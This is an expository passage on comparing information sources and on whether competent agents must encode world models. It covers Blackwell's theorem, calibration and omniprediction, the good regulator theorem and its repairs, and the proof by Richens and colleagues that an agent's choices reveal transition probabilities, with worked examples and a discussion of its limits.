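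Blackwell's theorem relates this to adding noise. Suppose a barometer gives warnings of rain, and a neighbour passes each warning on but gets it wrong one time in ten. Economists call the neighbour's version a *garbling* of the barometer's. Nobody can make better decisions with the neighbour's warnings than with the barometer's, because anyone with the barometer could add the same errors deliberately and act on the result. The converse is harder to prove. If one source is at least as good as another for every decision, then the worse source must be equivalent to a garbling of the better one. Blackwell proved this in 1951 for two possible states, such as rain and no rain, and left the general case open. Sherman and Stein then extended it to experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction. *Information and Learning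 in Economic Theory* (2022) adds another equivalent condition, that the better source produces beliefs that are more spread out around the same average.

In many pairs of sources, neither source passes this test against the other. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A barometer warns on every rainy day but also on half of the dry ones, while a radar never gives a false alarm but misses half of the rainy days. For someone with a threshold of 0.2, following the barometer leads to an average loss of 0.05 a day. With the radar, the chance of rain after no warning is still one in three, so that person brings the washing in every day, for an average loss of 0.10. At a threshold of 0.8, the average loss is 0.10 with the barometer and 0.05 with the radar. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's ordering "quite demanding" for this reason, and proposes a weaker one that can rank more pairs.

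Suppose one source of forecasts for a yes-or-no event is at least as good as another for every two-option decision, whatever the probability threshold for acting. It is then at least as good for every decision that depends on the event, including those with many options.

Blackwell's comparison assumes that the person knows how to interpret the source. A forecaster who says 0.2 whenever the true probability is 0.8, and 0.8 whenever it is 0.2, is as informative as one who states the true probabilities, provided the listener knows about the reversal. People who take the forecasts literally will often do the opposite of what they should. Blackwell's theorem is about the probabilities someone could recover from a source, while a scoring rule measures the accuracy of the probabilities as stated.

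### Forecasts for users nobody has met

A weather service can't know the threshold at which each reader of its forecasts will act. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues (2023) prove in *U-Calibration* that a good score on one sensible rule doesn't protect every reader. In their example, it rains on half the days. One forecaster says either 0 or 1 each day and is right on 80 per cent of both rainy and dry days. This forecaster's average Brier score is 0.20, where lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.5 every day scores 0.25.

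Suppose someone bets each day on whether it will rain. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't. A bet on a dry day wins 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. Betting on rain is worthwhile whenever its probability is above 0.1. With the forecaster who always says 0.5, the person bets on rain every day and makes 0.4 a day on average. With the forecaster who has the better Brier score, the average is only 0.3. When this forecaster says 0, the person bets on a dry day, but it rains on one in five of those days, and each rainy day loses 0.9. The Brier score adds up performance over all thresholds, so gains at thresholds in the middle outweigh this loss at 0.1. Kleinberg and colleagues show that every bounded proper scoring rule has the same weakness.

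The forecaster's problem is poor *calibration*. Forecasts are well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a forecast of 0.3, and likewise for every other number. If the forecaster had said 0.2 instead of 0 and 0.8 instead of 1, the person would have bet on rain every day and lost nothing by listening. Kleinberg and colleagues measure calibration error as

Cal = Σ<sub>p</sub> |p n<sub>p</sub> − m<sub>p</sub>|,

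where n<sub>p</sub> is the number of days with forecast p and m<sub>p</sub> is the number of those on which it rained. They prove that for any user whose gains and losses stay between −1 and 1, total regret is at most four times this error.

Good calibration is sufficient for every user, but it isn't necessary. If a forecaster who always says 0.5 instead moves each forecast by a different tiny amount toward the actual outcome, hardly anyone's decisions get worse, but the calibration error becomes very large. Each forecast now occurs only once, so the error formula compares a number near 0.5 with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore propose *U-calibration*, which measures error as the largest regret under any bounded proper scoring rule. For yes-or-no events, checking only rules with a single threshold gives the right answer to within a factor of two. They also describe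 a forecasting method whose expected U-calibration error over T days grows no faster than √T. No method can keep ordinary calibration error that low in the worst case.

Regret here compares the user with someone who follows the overall frequency of rain every day, whereas the earlier standard was someone who knows each day's true probability. In this climate, a forecaster who always says 0.5 leaves every user with zero regret but tells them nothing about whether it will rain tomorrow. Success at every goal therefore implies accurate prediction only if the standard of success is demanding enough.

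Work on *omniprediction* uses a stricter standard. *Omnipredictors* (2021) proposed training one predictor that people can later use for many losses without going back to the data. Each user applies a simple rule to the forecast to choose an action. The resulting actions must be almost as good, for that user's loss, as those of the best rule in a chosen comparison class. The true probabilities would meet this requirement for any class, but as *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) notes, they are usually unattainable.

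How much information an omnipredictor's forecasts need to contain depends on the comparison class. If the class contains only "always bring the washing in" and "never bring it in", a forecast of the overall frequency of rain is enough. If it contains every rule based on air pressure, the forecasts have to reflect how the chance of rain varies with pressure. An omnipredictor's forecasts don't have to be close to the true probabilities, but *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that it remains an omnipredictor as they move closer.

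The earliest method covered convex losses, which don't jump suddenly at a threshold. Recent work covers more of the losses that matter for yes-or-no decisions. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) compares how much data different methods need when the losses are bounded and proper. One approach treats the problem as a game in which one player looks for the mixture of losses on which the predictor does worst, and the other adjusts the predictor in response. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) explains that thresholds make this difficult because a proper loss can jump at any threshold, so in general no fixed, finite list of thresholds can stand in for all of them. *Panprediction* (2025) requires one predictor to serve many tasks as well as many losses.

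Serving many users with one forecast is harder when there are more than two possible outcomes. Kleinberg and colleagues show that forecasts can be well calibrated for each outcome separately and still serve some users badly. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) introduced *decision calibration*, which requires only that people who choose between a limited number of actions can't distinguish the forecasts from the true probabilities. The amount of data needed grows polynomially with the number of outcomes, rather than exponentially as it does for full calibration. The method improved decisions based on neural networks that classify skin lesions and everyday photographs. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) later showed that decision calibration is still computationally inefficient, even with enough data.

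### Rain falls whatever the forecaster does

All of this assumes that events don't depend on what anyone does about them. Levinstein states this assumption and excludes beliefs such as how likely you are to get a promotion if you bribe your boss. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, an imagined opponent fixes the whole sequence of outcomes before the first forecast, and the forecaster sees every outcome. The owner of the washing likewise finds out whether it rained, even after a wrong decision, and can use that to improve the next forecast.

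The corridor robot's forecasts, by contrast, are about what will happen *if* it goes left or right. Levinstein leaves out beliefs of this kind. The robot can check only the forecast for the corridor it chooses. Its goals may also take several steps, so one choice changes which decisions come next. However, Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that some goals of this kind still reduce to a bet between two options.

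## The good regulator theorem and its repair

Working out a forecast from the decisions based on it took many decisions, because a correct choice at one threshold reveals little about the forecast. A well-known theorem about control seems to need only one task to show that a regulator must be a model. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, claimed that anything that controls a system as successfully and as simply as possible must be a model of it. They worked in cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, and thought the result applied to brains as well as to air traffic control. Their proof supports a much weaker conclusion, but Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, showed that something close to their claim holds for a regulator that has to prepare for many different tasks.

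Conant and Ashby's account of control has five parts. Disturbances, D, affect a system, S, and a regulator produces a response, R. The system and the response together determine an outcome, Z, and some outcomes belong to a set of good ones, G. In their example, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. The disturbances include the wind and the angle of the bird's flight, the regulator is in the hunter's brain, and the outcome is good if the shot hits. The proof doesn't use G, though. It counts regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible:

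H(Z) = −Σ<sub>z</sub> p(z) log p(z).

Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcome becomes harder to guess.

### A small table of states and responses

Suppose the temperature of a room depends on the weather and on what a controller does.

| Response | Frost | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the room | 20° | 26° | 32° |
| Do nothing | 14° | 20° | 26° |
| Lower the blind | 14° | 20° | 20° |

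Sun, cloud and frost are equally likely. One controller lowers the blind in sun and does nothing under cloud, but in frost it tosses a coin to decide whether to heat the room. The room ends up at 20° five times in six and at 14° once in six, so the entropy of its temperature is about 0.65 bits. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) gets the same figure from a more abstract table.

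This controller isn't optimal. Moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy, and 20° is already the more likely outcome. If the controller heats the room in every frost, the entropy falls to zero.

The general proof uses the same step. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes chose at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes in the same state. One could then lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response with the more likely outcome, or either response if the outcomes were equally likely. But an optimal regulator already makes this entropy as low as possible, so it can't choose at random in this way.

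It may still choose at random between responses with the same outcome. Under cloud, for instance, doing nothing and lowering the blind both leave the room at 20°. Tossing a coin between them does no harm, but Conant and Ashby call a regulator that does so "unnecessarily complex". The simplest optimal regulator has a single response to each state, which means that its response is a function of the state:

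R = h(S).

In the example, h maps frost to heating, cloud to doing nothing, and sun to lowering the blind. Conant and Ashby use "model" to mean only this kind of function.

### Why the function need not be a model

A function can ignore its input. Suppose the room also has an air-conditioning unit that holds it at 20° in any weather. A controller that always switches the unit on has zero entropy and no randomness, so it meets every condition of the theorem. But it does the same thing in all weather, so an observer can't learn about the weather from it. Harwood doesn't think it is sensible to call such a regulator a model.

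Even if the response varies with the state, the regulator may not have had to work anything out. The proof describes a regulator by p(R|S), the probability of each response given the state, so the regulator receives the state as its input. Wentworth points out that a regulator could copy this input to its output and still count as a model of the system, however complex the system is.

The function also doesn't have to contain predictions. The controller's three rules depend on only three of the nine temperatures in the table. If heating the room in sun raised it to 40° instead of 32°, the same rules would still be optimal, and the same is true of the other five temperatures that never occur. So a regulator can be perfect at its one task even if nobody could work out from it what most of its possible actions would do.

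Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, concludes that the theorem provides no evidence that agents need internal models, because its definition of a model also covers systems that don't use one. He argues that a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, in a form the agent can use to guide its behaviour. The stronger reading, that regulation requires an internal model, is still common. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants it "entirely", but denies that the theorem has any bearing on whether machines are conscious.

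Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, try to preserve the slogan by changing what it means to have a model. They consider a deterministic agent that keeps itself and its environment within a set of good states, and prove that an observer can always interpret this agent as having beliefs about the environment. The observer picks a set of good combined states that the agent and environment never leave once inside. Whenever the agent is in state x, the observer interprets it as believing that the environment is in one of the states that go with x in that set. As the agent receives observations, these beliefs change as a careful reasoner's would, except that the agent may discard information.

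This theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop. Since a doorstop has only one state, its "belief" about the door never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept that this model is trivial and contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue. They conclude that any theorem like this must allow trivial models, and that a model depends partly on how the observer chooses to interpret the system.

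### Low entropy and good outcomes

Critics also object to entropy as the measure of success. Harwood repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably keeps a room at 350°F (about 177°C). The room's temperature has very low entropy, but the thermostat is useless. A reader commenting on Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. Cleaning them works only some of the time, so the regulator minimizes entropy by doing nothing, which leaves the streets reliably dirty.

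Wentworth replied that one can turn maximising expected utility into minimising entropy by defining a new outcome that is more random when utility is lower, such as a string of coin flips that gets longer as results get worse. This conversion isn't exact, because uncertainty about the string's length adds entropy. A certain loss of 2 produces two flips, or 2 bits. An even chance of losing 1 or 2 is better, but it produces 1.5 flips on average plus 1 bit for the uncertain length, or 2.5 bits in total. Multiplying every loss by ten corrects the ranking, because the totals become 20 and 16 bits.

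Another reader, responding to Harwood's later post *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, objected that a thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature without modelling anything, and that the theorem doesn't cover thermostats because its regulator never observes the outcome. Harwood replied that the set-up is a toy model and that he is interested in agents in general, not in building better thermostats. He added that a narrow spread of outcomes is often necessary for achieving a goal, though not sufficient.

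Conant and Ashby considered thermostats and similar devices inferior regulators because such devices react only after something has gone wrong, and so can never remove all the variation. A cow, by contrast, senses cold air at its skin and can generate heat before its blood cools. This is a reasonable comparison of designs, but it doesn't show that a regulator needs a model to do a good enough job.

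### The internal model principle

Francis and Wonham published a related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, in 1976. Wonham (2018) summarised it in two assertions. First, a controller contains an internal model if it regulates perfectly by error feedback, meaning that it responds to the gap between the actual and desired output. Second, if regulation stays perfect when the system's parameters change slightly, the controller must use error feedback and contain an internal model.

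Suppose a ship uses movable fins to cancel the roll from a steady swell, with a wave every ten seconds. If the controller works perfectly, the ship doesn't roll, so the controller has no error to respond to. But the fins have to keep moving to cancel each wave, so the controller must be able to produce a ten-second rhythm by itself. That rhythm is the internal model, and it matches the disturbance. An engineer who found it could predict the swell, but couldn't work out from the rhythm alone how the ship would respond if the fins moved differently.

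Wonham also proved an abstract version for deterministic systems. *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* sets out its main conditions:

- The controller and its environment stay within a set of good states once they have entered it.
- Any two different states in that set eventually lead to a difference in the controller's behaviour.
- As long as things are going well, the controller's next state depends only on its own current state.

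If all three conditions hold, each good state that the pair can occupy has its own controller state, so someone could follow the whole system by watching the controller alone. This is a much closer correspondence than the good regulator theorem provides, but it depends largely on the conditions. They don't hold for the corridor robot, for example, because its doors open at random and it has to respond to whether it got through.

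### A regulator that learns its task late

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two stages. In the first, the regulator receives some evidence, X, instead of the state itself, S, and must maximise expected utility. The *posterior*, P(S|X), gives the probability of each possible state given that evidence. If two pieces of evidence lead to the same posterior, the regulator faces the same decision in both cases, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to them in the same way. It therefore behaves as though it had calculated the posterior and discarded the evidence.

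Wentworth wasn't sure whether this also holds for a regulator that minimises entropy. For such a regulator, the best response to one piece of evidence depends on the responses to all the others, because together they determine how spread out the outcomes are. Harwood later proved that the result does hold in this case. He stressed that such results describe a regulator's behaviour, not its internal structure. A regulator could behave this way by looking up its response in a table, without calculating a probability.

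In the second stage, Wentworth separates the evidence from the decision. The regulator sees X and stores a summary of it, M. It then loses access to X and receives a second input, Y, which determines the game it plays. Its response can depend only on M and Y. The result depends on the response, the hidden state and the game.

For this to force the regulator to keep the posterior, the games have to be varied enough. Wentworth's condition is that for any two pieces of evidence x and x′,

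if P(S|x) ≠ P(S|x′), there is some game y in which the best responses after x and x′ differ.

A single game doesn't have to distinguish every pair of posteriors, as long as each pair has some game that distinguishes it. For simplicity, he also assumes only one optimal strategy.

Now suppose that x and x′ lead to different posteriors but the regulator stores the same summary for both. In the game where the best responses differ, it would have the same information in both cases and would respond in the same way, so it would be wrong in at least one of them. An optimal regulator must therefore store different summaries. If x and x′ lead to the same posterior, the best response is the same in every game, and storing different summaries would waste memory. For an optimal regulator that stores as little as possible,

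M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(S|x) = P(S|x′).

So the summary encodes the posterior and nothing else. Wentworth lists four conditions for this result: optimal decisions, information that arrives in at least two stages, a penalty for storing it, and later information that can select many different games. The penalty only removes surplus detail. A regulator with unlimited memory might keep a complete record of X, but that record would still determine the posterior.

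### What to remember about a coin

Suppose someone watches up to ten flips of a coin and later has to bet on further flips. The hidden state is the coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, and before the first flip every bias is equally likely. After h heads in n flips, the chance that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(n + 2). The posterior depends only on the numbers of heads and tails, not on their order.

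If the person knows they will make one bet on the next flip at even odds, they only have to remember which side has come up more often. Suppose instead that they will be offered a ticket that pays £1 if the next flip is heads, at a price they'll find out later. The ticket is worth buying if the chance of heads is greater than the price in pounds, so they have to remember that chance. It is one half after one head in two flips and after five heads in ten, so they can treat these two records as the same.

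The posteriors are different, though. Ten flips are stronger evidence that the coin is roughly fair, while after two flips it could easily have a large bias in either direction. That affects the chance of two heads in a row, which is

(h + 1)(h + 2) / ((n + 2)(n + 3)),

or 0.30 after one head in two flips and about 0.27 after five in ten. If a ticket that pays £1 for two heads costs 28p, the person should buy it after one head in two flips but not after five in ten. Anyone who might be offered this ticket has to remember which record they saw.

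| Bets that might come later | What the person has to remember | Number of different memories needed |
|---|---|---|
| The next flip, at even odds | Which side is ahead | 2 |
| The next flip, at any price | The chance of heads | 45 |
| The next flip or two heads in a row, at any price | The numbers of heads and tails | 66 |

There are 2,047 possible sequences of up to ten flips, but no set of bets on later flips requires more than 66 memories. The bets in the last row satisfy Wentworth's condition, because the two chances together determine h and n. Blackwell's theorem compares sources of information across every possible decision, but here two kinds of ticket are enough. With more complicated starting beliefs about the bias, bets on longer runs might be needed. Tickets on runs of every length would always be enough, because their chances together determine the whole posterior.

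### How much the repair establishes

*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* describes Wentworth's result as an obvious corollary of the minimal map theorem, which identifies the posterior as the smallest summary that keeps all the evidence about a state. It also argues that an agent with one fixed utility function needs to predict only how much utility its policies will produce. This is why "model-free" agents can succeed by learning how valuable their actions are without learning what states those actions lead to.

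This is compatible with the repair. The person with one bet at even odds needed only two memories, and the posterior became necessary only when the bets varied. The mathematics may well be simple, but Wentworth's condition on the games identifies when acting well requires as much information about the state as predicting well does.

It is harder to say whether real systems meet the condition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) calls the premises of the original theorem "highly unlikely to hold in real-world settings". The repair seems to fit neural networks better, since a network stores information from its training data in its weights and later responds to new inputs. One reader of Wentworth's post suggested that this could explain why networks trained on varied tasks form internal models. The reader doubted that any training set is varied enough to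 make every detail of the posterior matter, and expected a network to store only what had affected its performance. Wentworth broadly agreed, but said that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully matching the network's parts to the variables in the proof.

The repair also assumes perfect decisions, and small errors can hide real differences in belief. Suppose someone treats one head in two flips like five heads in ten. On a ticket that pays £1 if the next two flips are both heads, they would lose at most about 3p in expectation. If we allow losses of that size, we can no longer infer that they remember how many flips they saw.

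Finally, the posterior covers only the hidden state. For the coin, the state is a probability, so anyone who remembers the posterior can predict later flips. For the controller in the room, the state is the weather. Suppose the controller has only last night's barometer reading to go on when it learns in the morning what temperature the owner wants. If the owner's wishes vary enough, it must store the full posterior over frost, cloud and sun. Its strategy has to suit the effects of the heater and the blind, but Wentworth's theorem doesn't establish that anyone could recover those effects from the strategy. Richens and colleagues address that question by examining how a policy's choices change with its goal.

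## A proof that agents with many goals encode a world model

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent does well enough at enough goals in one environment, an observer can work out the environment's transition probabilities just from the agent's choices. The observer doesn't need access to the agent's memory or code, and the result holds however the agent learned. The theorem also bounds the error in the recovered probabilities, given the agent's failure rate and the depth of its goals.

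### The environment and the goals

The environment has to meet four conditions, and the corridor robot's building meets all of them.

- It is finite. The building has two states, the junction and the dock, and two actions, left and right.
- It is communicating, which means that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Nothing the robot does can lock it out of a state for good.
- It is stationary, so the probabilities never change.
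- The agent can observe the whole state. The robot can't see whether a door is open, but each door opens or shuts afresh on every trip, so its position is part of what happens next and not part of the current state.

The theorem also requires that there be at least two actions and that the agent not choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose at random or see only part of the world. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) also covers partial observation.

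A basic goal consists of a set of acceptable states and actions and a time for reaching it: "now", "next" or "eventually". Basic goals can be combined into sequences, which the agent must complete in order. If sequences are joined by "or", the agent can complete any one of them. For example, a goal of depth 2 might require a cleaning robot to eventually reach the kitchen and then turn on the dishwasher in the next step.

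Within a sequence, a "next" sub-goal allows only one attempt. A robot that has to go left at the junction and be at the dock in the next step fails permanently if the door is shut. Without this rule, the goals would reveal very little, because a robot that can keep trying will eventually reach the dock with probability 1, whether the door opens eight times in ten or once in a thousand.

The theorem assumes that the agent's failure rate is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with

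|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

### Reading a probability off the first move

Suppose the building manager has set the left-hand door to open three times in ten, and an observer wants to find out this number by watching the robot. The observer gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- go left on the first move, and find the left-hand door open at most k times in ten tries;
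- go right on the first move, and find the left-hand door open more than k times in ten tries.

The first move commits the robot to one of these. After that it has to keep trying the left-hand door, so nothing else it does affects its chances. The number of times the door opens, X, follows a binomial distribution, which gives the chances below.

| k | Chance of "at most k" | Chance of "more than k" | Best first move |
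|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The observer raises k one step at a time until the robot's first move switches from right to left. Here it switches at k = 3, and dividing 3 by the number of tries gives an estimate of 0.3. The estimate can be less accurate in other cases, but for a perfect agent with m tries it is within 1/m of the true probability, because the agent switches at the median number of successes, which is within 1 of the average.

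An imperfect agent might switch too early or too late. A robot with a failure rate of at most 0.1 can choose the worse option only if that option's chance is at least 90 per cent of the better one's. The two chances are not that close in any row of the table, so this robot must also switch at 3. An observer who sees the robot switch at 3 and knows the limit on its failure rate can conclude that the door opens with a probability between about 0.25 and 0.36.

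The general bound follows from the two choices on either side of the switch. Call the switching point k*. The agent chose "at most k*", so that option's chance must be at least 1 − δ times the chance of the alternative. Since the two chances add up to 1,

P(X ≤ k*) ≥ (1 − δ)/(2 − δ).

One step earlier, the agent chose "more than k* − 1", so P(X ≥ k*) is at least as large as the same fraction. A standard inequality, the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, limits the chance that X is t or more standard deviations above its average to 1/(1 + t²), and likewise below. So k* can't be more than 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation of X is √(mP(1 − P)), and dividing by m gives

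|P̂ − P| ≤ √( P(1 − P) / (m(1 − δ)) ).

Each try uses two sub-goals, one for going left at the junction and one for what the robot finds there. The first move adds one more sub-goal, so m tries require a depth of n = 2m + 1. Substituting m = (n − 1)/2 gives the theorem.

The observer can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to recover the whole world model. Richens and colleagues note that the proof uses only a small part of the goal family, about one goal for each value of k. By halving the range of k each time, the observer can find a switch among a thousand values with only about ten goals.

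### How accurate the model has to be

For the door that opens three times in ten, the theorem limits the error to these values:

| Goal depth n | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.02 |

The formula depends on the true probability, which the observer doesn't know. But P(1 − P) is at most a quarter, so the observer can use the bound for P = 0.5 instead. At a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, this raises the bound only from 0.069 to 0.075.

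In the last column, the agent might achieve as little as a tenth of the best possible chance of success, but its choices on goals of depth 10,000 still determine the probability about as precisely as those of a much better agent at depth 1,000. This is because a wrong belief raises the failure rate more on longer goals. For example, if k is 35 per cent of the tries, rounded down, a robot that believes the door opens four times in ten wrongly bets on "more than k". Its failure rate on that goal is 0.46 with 10 tries, 0.87 with 100, and more than 0.999 with 1,000. A robot whose failure rate is at most 0.9 on every goal of the greater depth therefore can't be that wrong about the door.

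For good agents, the bound is much looser than necessary. With 500 tries and a failure rate of 0.1, the robot has to switch at 149, 150 or 151, so the error is at most 0.002, about a tenth of the limit in the table. Richens and colleagues also derive a tighter approximation for low failure rates and deep goals, in which the error is the sum of a term proportional to δ/√n and a term proportional to 1/n.

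The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. Suppose the left-hand door jams once in a thousand trips and traps the robot until somebody frees it. At a depth of 100 and a failure rate of 0.1, the limit on the error is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability of a jam. That depth allows 49 tries, in which the most likely number of jams is zero whether the door jams once in a thousand trips or once in a hundred. A perfect robot would therefore make the same choices in both cases, and an observer would estimate the probability as zero. "At least one jam" becomes a better bet than "no jams" only at 693 tries, which requires a depth of 1,387. An agent can therefore excel at all shorter goals of this kind without having learned that the door ever jams.

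### Goals that end after one step

The bound gives no information at n = 1, where its denominator is zero. That could just be a weakness of the proof, so Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about *myopic* agents, which care only about the state immediately after their first action. Even if such an agent is perfect at every one-step goal, its choices can't be used to narrow the range of possible values for any transition probability.

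For each set of acceptable states, the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there. The same was true of the corridor robot when it had to dock on its next trip. If that robot goes left, the probabilities for the left and right doors could be 0.8 and 0.6, 0.02 and 0.01, or 0.5 and 0.5. The proof uses the case where the probabilities are equal. If every action has the same effects, every choice is optimal, so any set of choices is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1.

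Having many one-step goals doesn't help. An environment with 20 states has over a million sets of states, each of which defines a one-step goal. An agent could be perfect at all of them without revealing a single probability, whereas about ten deeper goals are enough to estimate the door's probability. The washing owner's one-step decisions revealed a forecast only because the consequences of being wrong varied. In this theorem the agent either achieves its goal or doesn't, so the observer can't vary the consequences and can change the odds only by changing how many events the goal depends on.

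### Recovering a model from trained agents

Richens and colleagues tested the idea in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The transition probabilities were random, but each action had at most five possible outcomes in any state, so that reaching a chosen state would take some planning. Each agent first moved at random for between 500 and 10,000 steps and built a model of the transition probabilities from this experience. It then pursued each goal with the policy that was best according to its model. There were ten agents for each amount of experience.

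The recovery procedure had access to the agents' choices but not their models. It was simpler than the one in the proof, and compared a run of successes with a run of failures. For the door that opens three times in ten, the robot might have to choose between finding it shut ten times in a row and finding it open k times in a row. The chance of ten shuts is 0.028, while the chance of two opens is 0.09 and of three opens 0.027. A perfect robot therefore switches to the shut run at k = 3. The observer places the switch at 2.5 and solves P<sup>2.5</sup> = (1 − P)<sup>10</sup>, which gives an estimate of 0.28.

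The error in the table below is the average absolute difference between the recovered probabilities and the true ones.

| Maximum depth of the goals | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Deeper goals reduced the error at first, but beyond a depth of about 100 they made almost no difference. The remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. There are 100 combinations of state and action, so an agent with 500 steps of experience has tried each one five times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from five tries gives an average error of about 0.13, and from 100 tries about 0.03. These are close to the errors in the bottom row, so the procedure seems to have recovered the agents' models quite accurately, including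 their mistakes.

The experimenters measured regret by the failure rate on each goal. Every group of agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, meaning they had no chance of achieving goals that a perfect agent could. This broke the theorem's main assumption, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The experimenters used the average failure rate instead. For each amount of experience, they found the greatest depth at which the agents kept this average to 0.04 or less. The average error fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of that depth, as the theorem's bound does.

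This suggests that an agent doesn't need to be reliable at every goal for the procedure to work, though the evidence comes from one kind of small environment. A more important limitation is that every agent had an explicit world model by design. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can find a known model, but not what it would find in a model-free agent. The theorem is interesting because it implies that model-free agents must also encode a world model if they are competent enough.

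### Are the goals forecasts in disguise?

The proof uses goals with little practical use, such as a robot finding a door open at most three times in ten. Only the robot's first move matters, so its whole task is to judge which of two events is more likely. A sceptic could say that the theorem's conclusion, that the agent is good at forecasting, is already one of its assumptions.

I think the description of these goals is fair, but the objection doesn't make the theorem uninformative. The agent never states a probability, and nobody scores it on one. Richens and colleagues also expect many other sets of goals to work, and they suggest looking for sets of simple "universal" tasks that would be sufficient. The goals in their experiment were already simpler than those in the proof. Their maintenance robot has an ordinary reason to compare probabilities, because it has to decide whether a repair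 or a search for an engineer is more likely to succeed.

Ordinary goals often don't involve choices between nearly equal options. A delivery robot might run hundreds of different errands, each with one route that is clearly better than the others. It could do almost perfectly, and its choices would reveal only which routes are better. "General" in the theorem means competent even at goals where the options are almost equally good. The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that does everything its owner wants but makes poor bets about doors, so such an agent isn't a counterexample.

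### What it means to contain a model

Richens and colleagues describe their result more strongly in their conference poster and lay summary than in the paper itself. The poster has the slogan "Agents = World models", and the lay summary of the conference version, *General agents need world models*, concludes that there is "no capability without understanding". The paper claims that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan, and it makes no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

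To see why this caution is necessary, suppose a robot follows a card that lists the better first move for the door for each value of k from 0 to 10. The robot will do perfectly on those goals, and an observer can recover an estimate of 0.3 from its choices. The card contains that information, but the robot has nothing it could use to work out the chance of finding the door open twice in a row. Thobani's standard requires predictions in a form that the agent can use to guide its behaviour, so by that standard the robot doesn't have a model of the door.

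The usual reply is that such a card couldn't cover enough goals. *What Environment Properties Select Agents for World Modeling* accepts that an infinite look-up table could imitate an agent perfectly, but argues that limited memory rules this out in practice. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. For example, ten tries of the door have 1,024 possible sequences of results, and any selection of those sequences, joined by "or", counts as a goal. That makes about 10<sup>308</sup> goals, far too many to list.

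However, the proof needs only a few of these goals for each probability, and a short card can cover those. Richens and colleagues present this as a strength because the theorem then applies to less capable agents. But requiring fewer goals also makes the theorem's conditions easier to meet by rote. The memory argument works only if the agent is competent across a very large family of goals, and even then it shows only that the agent must have some compact method for choosing, which needn't involve stored transition probabilities.

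Finding out whether an agent uses a model requires looking inside it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study the internal workings of neural networks, try to identify the activity that represents a feature of the world, such as the position of a piece on a game board. They then alter that activity and check whether the network acts as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues warn that this kind of test risks circular reasoning, because it assumes that the agent will respond sensibly to such changes, which comes close to assuming that it has a causal world model. Their own method works even on systems whose internal workings are secret, but it could miss a model that looking inside would find. An agent that has learned the right probabilities but plans badly will make poor choices, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that an observer can recover what it knows.

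Recovering the truth also differs from recovering what an agent believes. An older result by Savage shows that if someone's choices satisfy certain conditions of rationality, they act as if they had particular beliefs and desires, but those beliefs might be completely wrong. A robot that is sure the door opens six times in ten will switch at k = 6, and an observer will recover 0.6, which matches the robot's belief but is a bad estimate of how often the door opens. The theorem excludes this robot because it does badly at its goals. Richens and colleagues show that the same method recovers an agent's own beliefs if the agent does well by the standard of its own model, though this assumes from the start that it has a model.

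Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) observes that researchers use the term for everything from video generators to simulators, and that one can even see a policy as implicitly containing a world model. Zhu still treats the two as separate abilities, because a policy predicts which action to take, while a model of the dynamics predicts what the action will lead to. The theorem shows that one can calculate a model of the dynamics from the policy of a sufficiently competent agent, but not that the agent itself can do the calculation.

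### Intelligence without representation

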